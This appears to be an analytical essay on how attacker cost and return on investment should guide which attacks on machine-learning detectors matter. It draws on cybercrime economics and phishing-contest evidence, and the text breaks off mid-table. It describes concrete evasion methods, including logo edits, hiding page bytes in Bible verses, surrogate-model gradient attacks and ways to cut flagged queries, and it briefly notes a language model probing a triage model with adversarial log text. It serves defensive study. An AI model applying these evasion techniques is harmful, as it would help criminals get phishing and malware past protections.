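# Attacker cost and return on investment as a guide to which attacks on machine learning matter

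## Background: attacks on machine-learning systems and the case for counting their cost

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In its taxonomy of such attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of this work assumes an attacker who knows the target model in full, or who can send it thousands of inputs and study the answers. But commercial systems mostly face criminals who want money, and defenders tend to expect these criminals to use the cheapest attack that works. On this view, the attacker's costs and returns are a guide to which attacks deserve attention, and many attacks in the literature do not deserve much.

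### What a detector does

A detector is a program that sorts incoming items into harmless and malicious ones. Email providers use detectors to catch spam, banks use them to catch fraudulent payments, and security companies use them to catch malware, which is software that harms a machine or its owner. Browser makers use them to catch phishing pages, which imitate login or payment pages to get visitors to enter their passwords or card numbers.

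A machine-learning detector learns its rule from examples instead of following rules that people write by hand. Engineers label a set of items, turn each one into numbers (the pixels of a screenshot, the words of a message, the characters of a web address) and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model gives each new item a score, say between 0 and 1, and the surrounding system blocks any item that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more phishing but also blocks more legitimate pages, so in practice every detector lets some phishing through.

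Enhanced Protection, an optional mode of Google's Chrome browser, has more than a billion users. Ackerman and Li (2025), in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection*, report that it uses models trained on millions of real-world examples to tell real sites from malicious ones. It also compares a suspicious page's address and contents with those of trusted sites. The model is only one component, as in most deployed systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, stress that preprocessing steps, hand-written rules and human analysts surround the model, and that an attacker has to get past all of them.

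### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

Evasion means getting malicious input past a detector after its training is over. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input.

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If a company retrained its phishing detector on user reports, an attacker could file thousands of reports that label phishing pages as safe. In a subtler version, called a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair a small mark with the label "harmless", and the trained model then classifies any page with that mark as harmless.

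Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many inputs. The copy may be valuable in itself, since someone paid to develop the original, or it may help the attacker prepare an evasion attack. Most research on attacks concerns evasion. However, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

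### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge has the model's architecture (the layout of its computations), its parameters and its training data. An attacker with no knowledge knows only that some detector is in place. Limited knowledge is anything in between, such as knowing the type of model but not its parameters. Researchers often call these cases white-box, black-box and grey-box. Apruzzese and colleagues found these terms used so loosely that one paper's grey box matched another's white box, and they recommend "full", "limited" and "no knowledge" instead.

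Knowledge of a model is separate from access to it. Someone who knows nothing about a model may still be able to send it inputs, called queries, and observe its responses.

Researchers often assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the system because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, this permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of how well a defence holds. But *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, calls the assumption unrealistic because outsiders cannot see inside a deployed detector.

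### One phishing page, three routes

Suppose a criminal has copied a bank's login page. A phishing detector gives the copy a score of 0.97 and blocks any page that scores above 0.5. The criminal needs a version that scores 0.5 or lower and still fools the bank's customers. An attack route is a way of reaching that goal, whether or not it involves the model.

#### Editing the page by hand

The attacker guesses what the phishing detector relies on and alters it, for example by cropping, blurring or stretching the logo, or by misspelling "password". Apruzzese and colleagues found such tricks on live phishing pages. The edits can be small. In one example from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), the attacker replaces the word "facebook" in a text logo with "FACEBOOK" in another font. Deleting the logo also defeats detectors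 that match logos, because they then have no brand to check against the web address. Editing a page by hand requires some sense of how detectors work, but no access to the model's internals.

#### Searching with repeated queries

Here the criminal submits the page, changes something, submits it again, and keeps whatever lowers the detector's score. This is fairly easy if the detector returns its score, since every query shows whether the last change helped. The search is harder if the detector returns only "blocked" or "allowed", because most small changes don't alter the verdict. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

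The number of queries an attack uses varies greatly with the method. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which four teams got ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The team that used the fewest queries sent 320, while the team that used the most, probably with an automated search, sent 9,982.

A language model can now attack by trial and error without human help. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of models that triage security alerts, an attacking model wrote text into the log fields that an intruder controls, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again, up to eight times per case.

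Some detectors are inconvenient to query. To test a phishing page against the commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, a criminal would have to subscribe to the product, open the page and wait to see whether its address appeared on a blocklist.

#### Building a surrogate to compute gradients

A gradient gives, for every number in the input, the direction and rate at which the model's output would change if that number rose slightly. An attacker who has the gradient no longer needs to guess which changes to the input matter.

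Write x for the input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. In the standard research setting the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model most wrong while staying within a size limit ε:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

A gradient-based attack solves this approximately. It computes the gradient of L, moves every input number a small step in the direction that raises L, and repeats. Small changes are enough because the input contains so many numbers. A greyscale screenshot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million brightness values, and if a barely visible change to each one lowered the score by a millionth, together the changes would lower it from 1 to 0.

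All this requires access to the model's internals, which the criminal in the example lacks. The criminal can instead use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real detector. One way to build it is to train it on a private collection of phishing and legitimate pages. Another is to query the real detector and train the surrogate on its outputs, which is model extraction used for evasion. The criminal then computes gradients on the surrogate, alters the page until the surrogate classifies it as legitimate, and tries the altered page on the real detector. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. NIST lists a case in which researchers used a surrogate to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

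To use a surrogate, an attacker has to gather data, train the model and translate the altered numbers back into a web page that still loads and still looks like the bank's. Training on the target's answers also uses queries. The winners of the 2021 contest reported that they had first planned to replicate the target model, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had needed only a few hundred queries.

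### Fixed cost, marginal cost and return

Fixed cost is what the attacker spends once, before the first attempt, on learning the craft, building a tool or training a surrogate model. Marginal cost is what the attacker spends on each further attempt, such as a new web address and ten minutes of editing. In remarks that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not the mathematical optimisation. Building such a tool is mostly a fixed cost.

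Marginal cost matters greatly in phishing because phishing pages are short-lived. TechRound reported that Google's security team puts the average life of a malicious site at under ten minutes, so a phisher needs a steady supply of new ones.

Net profit is total return minus total cost, and return on investment (ROI) is net profit divided by total cost. In an invented example, hand editing costs $100 to learn and $10 a page, while a surrogate-based tool costs $2,000 to build and $1 a page. Both methods get pages past the detector equally well, and a page brings in $30 on average.

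| Pages | Route | Total cost | Total return | Net profit | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hand editing | $1,100 | $3,000 | $1,900 | 173% |
| 100 | Surrogate tool | $2,100 | $3,000 | $900 | 43% |
| 1,000 | Hand editing | $10,100 | $30,000 | $19,900 | 197% |
| 1,000 | Surrogate tool | $3,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | 900% |

The tool overtakes hand editing at about 211 pages. "Expensive" therefore means little until one knows how many attempts will share the fixed cost.

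Ranking attacks by net profit can also give a different order than ranking them by ROI. Spending $10 to get back $50 is an ROI of 400% and a profit of $40. Spending $1,000 to get back $3,000 is an ROI of 200%, but the profit is $2,000. An attacker short of money has reason to look at ROI, while one with money to spare and few opportunities will care more about net profit.

### The argument in five premises

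The case for using attacker cost as a guide runs as follows.

1. Attackers weigh return against cost. They attempt an attack when they expect it to bring in more than it takes, counting time and the risk of getting caught as well as money.
2. Several routes usually reach the same goal. Besides the three above, a phisher can go around the model entirely. Google notes that some sites display themselves differently to evade security crawlers, the programs that visit pages in order to check them. The detector then scores a harmless page, perhaps quite correctly, while victims get another.
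3. Routes that need gradients, many queries or rare expertise cost more. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write as members of the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. They call gradient-based methods computationally expensive and add that these methods typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give.
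4. Cheaper routes still work. In the Microsoft team's experience, basic techniques often do as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better.
5. Defenders and researchers should put their effort where attacks are both likely and damaging.

Together, premises 1 to 4 imply that attackers will leave the costly routes mostly unused. This prediction depends on all four premises. A phisher might well pay for a gradient-based attack if he did not care about money, had run out of cheap routes, or sent enough pages to spread the cost of the tool across them.

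Premise 5 turns the forecast into advice by adding the damage an attack does and the cost of stopping it, which the other premises leave out. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a system's designer first compare the attacker's likely benefit with the attacker's cost to get a rough likelihood of attack. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do to estimate the risk, and builds a countermeasure if the risk justifies the expense. A cheap attack that does little harm can therefore rank below a rarer one that does a lot.

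Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made an early version of the case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In response to researchers' worry that subtle changes to a stop sign could fool self-driving cars, they argued that knocking the sign over is much easier and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group of academics and industry practitioners, later focused on the economics.

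Most of the resistance comes from people who test defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence should survive an attacker who knows how it works, because its design will not stay secret. They also argue that a model which fails against small, artificial changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, so the artificial test is worth running even if no criminal would attack that way. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the one about the stop sign, so the two camps overlap. Others dispute how weak an outsider is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested nine surrogate-based attacks across 181 models and concluded that researchers had severely underestimated such attacks, especially against models with defences.

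## Do attackers weigh cost against return? Evidence from cybercrime

According to premise 1, attackers attempt an attack when they expect its return to exceed its cost. Criminals don't publish their financial records, so researchers mostly test this indirectly. They work out what an attacker who weighs cost against return would do, then compare that with the attacks that security software and bait computers record. Nearly all of this research is about passwords, spam, scams and flaws in ordinary software, which have a much longer record of real attacks than machine learning does.

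### Why an attack that works may not pay

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why so few users are harmed when so many have poor security habits. In a survey they cite, 90% of users reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates at the time were that fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account in a given year. If attackers exploited every weakness they could, careless users would be victims far more often.

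Their answer lies in how mass attackers spend money. Security analysts usually picture one attacker facing one defender, who is then only as safe as her weakest point. An attacker who wants that particular person does look for the route with the best chance of success per dollar against her. A mass attacker sends the same attack to a crowd and doesn't know beforehand who will fall for it. His expected profit is

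$$U = (1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,G_i \;-\; C(N)$$

Here N is the number of people attacked, and p_i is the chance that person i succumbs, which falls as that person takes more care. G_i is what the attacker can extract from person i, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud even if the person succumbs, and C(N) is the cost of reaching everybody. A few defenceless people with a lot of money in the bank don't make U positive, because the attacker pays to reach everybody and can't attack only the easy victims without knowing who they are.

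Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with made-up numbers. A woman with $100 in her bank account uses her dog's name as the password. They assume that 1% of customers do the same, that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. Multiplying the three gives one open account per million people attacked. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same account, so each makes an average of $1 per million people. Looking up a million dogs' names would cost more than that. The multiplication assumes the three percentages are independent, which they probably aren't, but the error would have to be enormous to make the attack profitable.

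So the woman is safe because most other customers are either careful or careless in a different way. How common a weakness is matters at least as much as how bad it is. The ten most popular passwords in one leaked list were used on about 2% of accounts, so an attacker who tries those ten gets in 20,000 times as often as one who looks for dogs' names.

Attackers may also pass over a profitable attack when an easier one is available. Academic researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves did not need it, because the same shops accepted American cards that lacked the protection.

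One of their examples is now out of date. They argued that a thief with a thousand stolen Facebook passwords would have perhaps a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single bank account, so password reuse did less harm than experts feared. Criminals now automatically try stolen usernames and passwords on many sites, a practice called credential stuffing, and they can sell access to accounts worth far less than bank accounts. The formula still holds, but the attacker's cost, C(N), has fallen and more accounts are worth stealing. A finding that an attack is unprofitable therefore depends on costs and returns at the time.

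The paper explains why reported harm is low, but there could be other causes, and part of the reason might be that some victims never noticed. The model does establish that an attack's ability to work on somebody is very weak evidence that anyone will carry it out.

Cremonini and Martini (2005) proposed a ratio for defenders called return on attack. It divides the gain an attacker expects from a successful attack by the cost of the attack before the target adopts a security measure plus the extra loss the measure causes the attacker. If a $1,000 gain costs $200 to obtain, the return on attack is 5. A measure that costs the attacker another $300 lowers it to 2. If two security products would save a company the same amount, the company should prefer the one that lowers this ratio more. Return on attack uses the attacker's gross gain, whereas ROI uses net profit.

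### The cost of chasing people who never pay

Cost matters even for spam, where another email costs almost nothing, because so few emails lead to a purchase. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that visitors reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. In 26 days, nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88 in total, or about one attempted purchase per 12.5 million emails.

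Spammers for hire reportedly charged around $80 per million messages, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to earn those $2,700. The campaign made sense only for people who already controlled the hijacked computers. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were selling the pills themselves or working closely with the sellers. They estimated that their study had altered about 1.5% of the network's output, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at roughly $7,000 a day.

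Most frauds require work after the first email. In an advance-fee scam, the scammer promises a share of a fortune, often a West African one, and then asks for a series of payments to release it. The scammer has to correspond at length with everyone who replies, and most of them eventually see through the story. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats these people as false positives, meaning targets who take effort and yield nothing.

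Let d be the fraction of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who won't. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If 1% of the people who reply would pay, the gain from a success has to exceed 99 times the cost of a failure. This suggests why the emails are so absurd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people reply, ten of them would pay a net $1,000 each, and each of the others takes up $20 of the scammer's time. The ten payers bring in $10,000 and the other 990 people cost $19,800, so the scammer loses $9,800. A sillier email might put off nine-tenths of the people who would never pay and half of those who would. Five payers then bring in $5,000 and 99 non-payers cost $1,980, so the scammer makes $3,020.

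An attacker who can't get people to select themselves has to guess who is worth the effort. Herley considers an attacker who ranks a profitable target above an unprofitable one 90% of the time and gains nine times as much from a success as a failure costs him. When one person in ten is profitable, the best plan reaches about 82% of the profitable people, or 8.2% of the population. When only one in a hundred is, it reaches about 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in profitable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. The attacker also struggles to improve his guesses, because he would need to learn from many victims and can't afford to find them.

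Herley deduces the scammers' reasoning from the arithmetic of cost and return, without interviewing any of them. A scammer who never did this arithmetic and copied old emails that had brought in money would send the same absurd stories.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes mass attacks, whose cost barely depends on the number of people reached, from targeted attacks, which need effort for each person. Revenue from a mass attack grows in proportion to its reach while costs grow more slowly, and "in that case, you attack everyone as often as possible", as he put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and can compete only by finding victims of much higher value. This requires value to be concentrated among a few people and visible to outsiders. Wealth and fame are concentrated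 in this way, so nearly everyone else is worth too little to justify individual effort.

But a victim's wealth alone doesn't make an attack worthwhile. Someone who steals a millionaire's banking password and can't move the money irreversibly has wasted the effort.

### Why mass attackers keep old exploits

Another large expense for criminals who break into computers is writing exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend. Writing a reliable exploit takes time and expertise, but running it against another thousand machines takes little of either. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, built a theory on this gap between fixed and marginal cost, in which a work-averse attacker won't write a new exploit while the old one still earns enough.

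In the model, an exploit initially works on a fraction θ of N machines. Owners install patches (updates that remove the flaw) at a rate λ, so after time t the exploit works on

$$N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

machines, and revenue shrinks accordingly. At any point the attacker can pay a fixed cost C for another exploit, which opens an additional fraction Δθ of the machines. Each machine earns r, keeping an exploit in service costs next to nothing, and the attacker discounts future money at a rate δ. The best moment to pay for the new exploit is then

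$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta\,N\right)$$

The formula applies when the term in brackets is at least 1, meaning the exploit is expensive compared with what it adds. The wait grows with C and shrinks when the attacker earns more from each machine or when the new exploit gives access to many new machines. Traditional security analysis assumes an attacker who exploits whatever he can, which is the special case where C is close to zero.

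Three predictions about mass attackers follow.

- They use one vulnerability per software version. A second exploit for the same version opens the same machines, so Δθ is zero and C buys nothing.
- They choose vulnerabilities of low complexity, where an exploit works reliably without depending on conditions outside the attacker's control. These exploits cost less to develop.
- They adopt new exploits slowly. At ordinary discount rates, the wait should exceed 100 days.

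Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records they collected in July 2013 from Symantec's security software. The records came from more than a million computers and covered up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are 2.3 million records, each describing a pair of successive attacks. There were 1,573 distinct signatures.

To test the prediction about software versions, they checked whether the later attack in each pair used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. It usually did in all four categories of software. The model also implies that attackers who do switch should move to a different version of the program rather than to a second flaw in the same version. This held for plug-ins such as Flash Player. Server software showed no clear difference, and productivity software had no switches of either kind to compare.

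The results for Internet Explorer contradicted the prediction, and the researchers traced the problem to a single pair of vulnerabilities. The exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the variables renamed, so the extra exploit took almost no work. Without that pair, the results followed the predicted order. I think this explanation is consistent with the model, but the researchers reached it after seeing the result.

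The evidence on complexity is harder to interpret. In a regression that controlled for users' location and habits, low-complexity vulnerabilities were associated with 27 to 37% fewer attacked machines, depending on the estimation method. The model implies this even if attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities, because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to recover its cost, but other explanations could produce the same association. Ransbotham and Mitra tested the effect of complexity more directly in a study of 333 vulnerabilities from 2006 and 2007. Attacks that needed complex methods spread later, but their volume was only about 4 to 5% lower.

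The claim with the clearest support is that attackers adopt new exploits slowly. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, they still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. A machine became more likely to receive an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after about 800 days. An earlier analysis of Symantec's records by Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, similarly found that attackers replaced an exploit after about two years.

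With 2.3 million records, even a trivial effect is statistically significant, so the share of variation explained is more informative. The full regression explained 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and under 2% without the controls for users and places. Development cost is therefore at most one influence among many. Allodi and colleagues concede that a shortage of people able to write exploits, or difficulty finding suppliers, could produce the same delays. They think a shortage unlikely because many sellers compete on underground markets, but they can't confirm this because their data doesn't identify individual attackers.

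The model assumes that attackers can keep an old exploit working by superficially disguising it, which takes minutes. This matters for machine-learning detectors because one that recognised every variant of an attack would remove that option. The authors accept that they would then have to revise the model.

### Most device malware tries passwords first

Attackers avoid the cost of an exploit when they can attack without one. Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues (2023), in *Bin there, target that*, studied malware for internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras. Between 2018 and 2021 they left real, vulnerable devices open to attack and collected 11,893 malware programs from them. They then ran each program in an isolated environment to observe its behavior.

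They report that 78% of the programs targeted no particular vulnerability and only looked for devices with weak passwords. This figure is slightly too high because it includes 2,256 programs that did not try to spread during the test. Of the 9,637 that did try, 7,008 (73%) used only lists of known usernames and passwords, and the other 2,629 carried exploits.

Even the programs that contained exploits mostly used the same few. The most common exploit appeared 2,177 times, compared with 23 for the median exploit. It targeted a Huawei router, the most widespread of the targeted devices, with about 1.5 million units visible on the internet. A patch had been available since around the time the flaw was discovered.

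Al Alsadi and colleagues also looked for what made an exploit popular. A tenfold increase in the number of reachable devices was associated with 25% more use. Each extra step needed to install the patch was associated with 30% more use, presumably because fewer owners installed it. Each extra line in the public sample exploit was associated with about 1% less use. The official severity score made no detectable difference. These results are roughly what one would expect if attackers consider how many machines they can reach and how many hours the work takes, although the regression had only 49 observations for twelve variables.

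### Do attackers still adopt new exploits slowly?

The Symantec records are more than a decade old, and exploitation appears to have become much faster since then. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, reported that of the vulnerabilities it added to its list in the first half of 2025, attackers had exploited 32% on or before the day of public disclosure.

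These numbers cover the first use of a vulnerability by anyone, including spies, and leave out the many vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. The work-averse model concerns when most attackers switch to a new exploit. One skilled group can use a flaw within hours while thousands of other attackers continue to use old code. The device malware shows both patterns. The second most common exploit of 2018 to 2021 targeted a flaw from 2014, while an exploit for another flaw appeared in malware about a month after the flaw was published in August 2021.

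Still, the delays of 100 days and two years describe the years around 2010 and are a poor guide for 2026. They depended on a high C. The model's formula gives a shorter wait when C is lower, and language models lower C by helping to write exploits. Expensive exploits probably still spread later than cheap ones, but a company that scheduled its updates by the old figures today would be taking a serious risk.

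### Attackers who misjudge, or who want something other than money

Premise 1 concerns what attackers expect, which can be wrong. A beginner may buy a spam campaign that costs ten times what it earns. Florêncio and Herley reply that criminals repeat and copy attacks that make money and abandon those that don't, so the surviving attacks are mostly profitable even if nobody calculated anything. This argument works for mass crime, where the same attack runs thousands of times and losses show up quickly. It doesn't rule out a small but steady number of unprofitable attacks from newcomers who each lose money once. It also works badly for rare, expensive attacks, because nobody has made enough attempts to learn what they return.

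Habit is a harder objection to answer, because an attacker acting from habit and one avoiding work would both keep the same exploit for two years. They should behave differently when costs change. One pair of flaws in the device study appeared in malware a few times after disclosure in November 2018 and then disappeared. The pair returned for several months after someone published a sample exploit in April 2020. The copied Internet Explorer exploit fits this pattern. Both cases suggest that attackers respond when somebody else has done the work, but two cases can't show how quickly most attackers respond. Whether the reason is thrift or habit matters little for the forecast that costly attacks go unused, but it matters a lot once a costly attack becomes cheap, because habit would delay its spread and thrift would not.

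Some attackers want status, revenge or a political result. Allodi and colleagues allow for this by including reputation on hacker forums in revenue. But it is better to restrict premise 1 to attackers who want money, because if every satisfaction counts as a return, no attack could contradict the premise. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude from their model attackers who know the victim, who act from emotion or curiosity, or who value the target beyond its market price. The objection therefore doesn't affect the premise for mass crime, but the premise fails for a vengeful former employee, who may willingly spend a month on an attack that earns nothing.

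State-backed groups are the hardest case, because they have large budgets and goals that can't be measured in money. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) assembled public reports on 86 "advanced persistent threats" and more than 350 of their campaigns between 2008 and 2020. These are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods, many of them on behalf of governments. Most campaigns that exploited software used vulnerabilities that were already public. Of the campaigns that relied on phishing emails tailored to the victim, 130 used no software vulnerability and 122 used at least one.

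These groups moved faster than mass attackers. Di Tizio and colleagues estimated that a company that waited a month before installing each update faced 4.9 times the odds of compromise of one that updated immediately, and a company that waited three months faced 9.1 times the odds. Even with immediate updates, between 14% and 33% of the campaigns could still have succeeded. The reports also cover only discovered campaigns, and attacks through unknown flaws are more likely to escape discovery, so the true share of costly methods is probably higher. State-backed groups seem to use cheap methods when those are enough, but unlike spammers, they can pay for more expensive ones if needed.

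## What counts as cost: input changes, queries, computation, money and labour

Premise 3 is that attacks which need gradients, many queries or rare expertise cost more than the alternatives. Checking this requires a measure of cost, and researchers usually use one that their experiment already records, such as how much the input changed, how many queries the attack sent or how long the computer ran. A criminal spends money and working hours, and loses accounts. The choice of measure matters because the same attacks can rank in opposite orders under different measures.

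### Size of the input change

Image researchers usually use ε, the limit on the size of the input change in the formula for gradient-based attacks, as a proxy for cost. They measure that size as the largest change to any one pixel, or as a distance that combines the changes to all pixels.

Measuring the size of the change makes sense for photographs. An altered photo of a cat counts as a successful attack only if it still shows a cat, and a small enough change guarantees that without anyone checking each picture. People are also less likely to notice a small change. But neither reason makes size an expense. A computer can alter a million pixels about as easily as one, so size affects the attacker's costs only if a larger change makes detection more likely.

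Apruzzese and colleagues point out that nobody inspects a program's bytes by eye, so an attacker can change as many bytes of malware as he likes, provided it still works. In a 2020 contest for evading malware detectors, the winners got all their samples past every detector by using a well-known trick, embedding the malware in another program. This is an enormous change by any distance measure. A tiny change can be harder to make, because one wrong byte may stop a program from running.

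Web pages are similar. The rules of the 2021 phishing contest required an altered page to produce exactly the same screenshot as the original. In their first successful attack, the winners, two data scientists at Kaspersky, turned every byte of the page into a number, hid the numbers among Bible verses, and added code that rebuilt the page when it loaded. Each byte took up at least four times as much space, but a visitor would have seen no difference. Size caused trouble with only one page, which had many images. It exceeded the 10-megabyte upload limit and then loaded so slowly that the screenshot check failed.

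A better measure for such data would weight each change by how hard it is to make. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues that does this for input features. In a fraud detector, for example, a thief can easily change the amount of a payment, but changing the age of the account takes months.

### Queries

The first attack that used only a model's decisions needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find a small change to an image that fooled the model. Later methods cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The number of queries is a fair measure of cost if every query has the same price, as on a cloud service that charges per image.

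Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that security systems rarely work like that. Someone who uploads a selfie to a social network pays next to nothing. If the network's detector labels an upload as pornographic, the network blocks it and may suspend the account. They call a query "flagged" if the detector labels it as bad, whatever it really shows, and write the cost of an attack as

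$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here Q_total is the total number of queries and c_0 is the small cost of each, such as bandwidth. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries and c_flagged is the additional cost of each, such as part of the price of a new account.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. When Debenedetti and his co-authors ran five of them against an image classifier, at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump sent 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged, and the Boundary attack sent 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged.

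An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Many of these attacks repeatedly search the line between a malicious image and a harmless one for the point where the classification changes. The standard search halves the interval each time, so about half of its queries are flagged. The attacker can instead move in small steps from the harmless end until a query is flagged. With 1,000 possible positions, halving takes about ten queries, roughly five of them flagged, while stepping takes about 500 on average, with only one flagged.

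The new attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed far more extra harmless queries than others. Their version of an attack called RayS sent less than half as many flagged queries as the original and two to three times as many harmless ones. Their version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied the harmless ones by 350 to 1,400. Even at the favourable end of both ranges, an attacker who started from the 1,752 queries above would avoid about 420 flagged queries by sending some 280,000 more harmless ones. This lowers the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query costs at least 650 times as much as a harmless one. The researchers put the necessary ratio at about 1,000.

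*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that they overlooked the cost of harmless queries, so their stealthiest attacks sent millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. Their formula does include this cost, as c_0, but they often set it to zero when designing and comparing attacks. The objection therefore applies more to their experiments than to their formula.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. If so, a measure of attacker cost should not weight all flagged queries equally, because the two-hundredth may hurt the attacker far more than the first. Suppose a platform closes an account after five flagged uploads. The original RayS attack, with 244 flagged queries, would need 49 accounts, and the platform might well notice that many accounts uploading variants of one picture.

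Facebook's anti-spam system shows how a platform can make repeated probing difficult. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, the system first looks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally classifies the content itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check stopped him, so a rejected query may reveal nothing about the content classifier.

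A thousand queries can cost a few dollars on a pay-per-use service, but can use up dozens of accounts on a social network. Debenedetti and his co-authors recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can work out the cost for the system they care about.

### Computation and engineering

Computing is often the smallest cost. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study of the fact-checking system on the social network X, trained a model to predict how the system would score a piece of text. Converting the whole text archive, about 110 million tokens (word fragments), into numbers that a model can use costs about $20 at list price and nothing under one provider's free allowance. Training then takes a few hours of processor time.

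Some attacks need much more computing than this. For example, an attacker who wants gradients from a large language model has to run a large model. But the computing bill is a poor guide to how much other work an attack takes.

Sophos executive Konstantin Berlin made the remark about tool building quoted in the background section during a Twitter exchange in July 2022. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the company's AI group, had posted that resistance to adversarial examples was not a first priority there. Battista Biggio, who researches such attacks, largely agreed, but thought that searching over realistic changes to program files could still reveal blind spots. Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritise this when many more common attacks already got past detectors. He bet that if someone deployed most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours, and the attacker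 would have to rewrite the program that generates the malicious files.

Biggio replied that the changes, such as adding sections to a file, were legitimate. He said researchers had meant only to show that some designs were much less secure than others, not to beat a complete antivirus product.

Berlin gave no figures, and he works for a company that sells the defence. His bet also concerns attacks "at scale", and Apruzzese and colleagues identify this focus on scale as the reason the two sides misunderstood each other. A mass attacker sends out thousands of files, and a security company can look for what they have in common. Someone who sends one file to one victim gives the company much less to compare and may not need a tool that produces variety. Berlin's claim about engineering is plausible for mass attackers but doesn't apply to targeted ones.

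### Counting labour in the 2021 phishing contest

The 2021 contest is a rare case in which outsiders can compare several successful attacks on the same target by both queries and time. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organiser's own account, contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get each past seven detectors of increasing difficulty. A page got past a detector if the detector's estimated probability of phishing fell below 0.1. Each success earned a point, and a tie went to the team with fewer queries. Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors once took 70 queries.

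Nine teams took part, and four earned all 70 points. The dates below come from records that the organisers gave to Apruzzese and colleagues.

| Place | Queries | People | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kaspersky) | 320 | 2 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Unknown | Day 31 | Day 41 |
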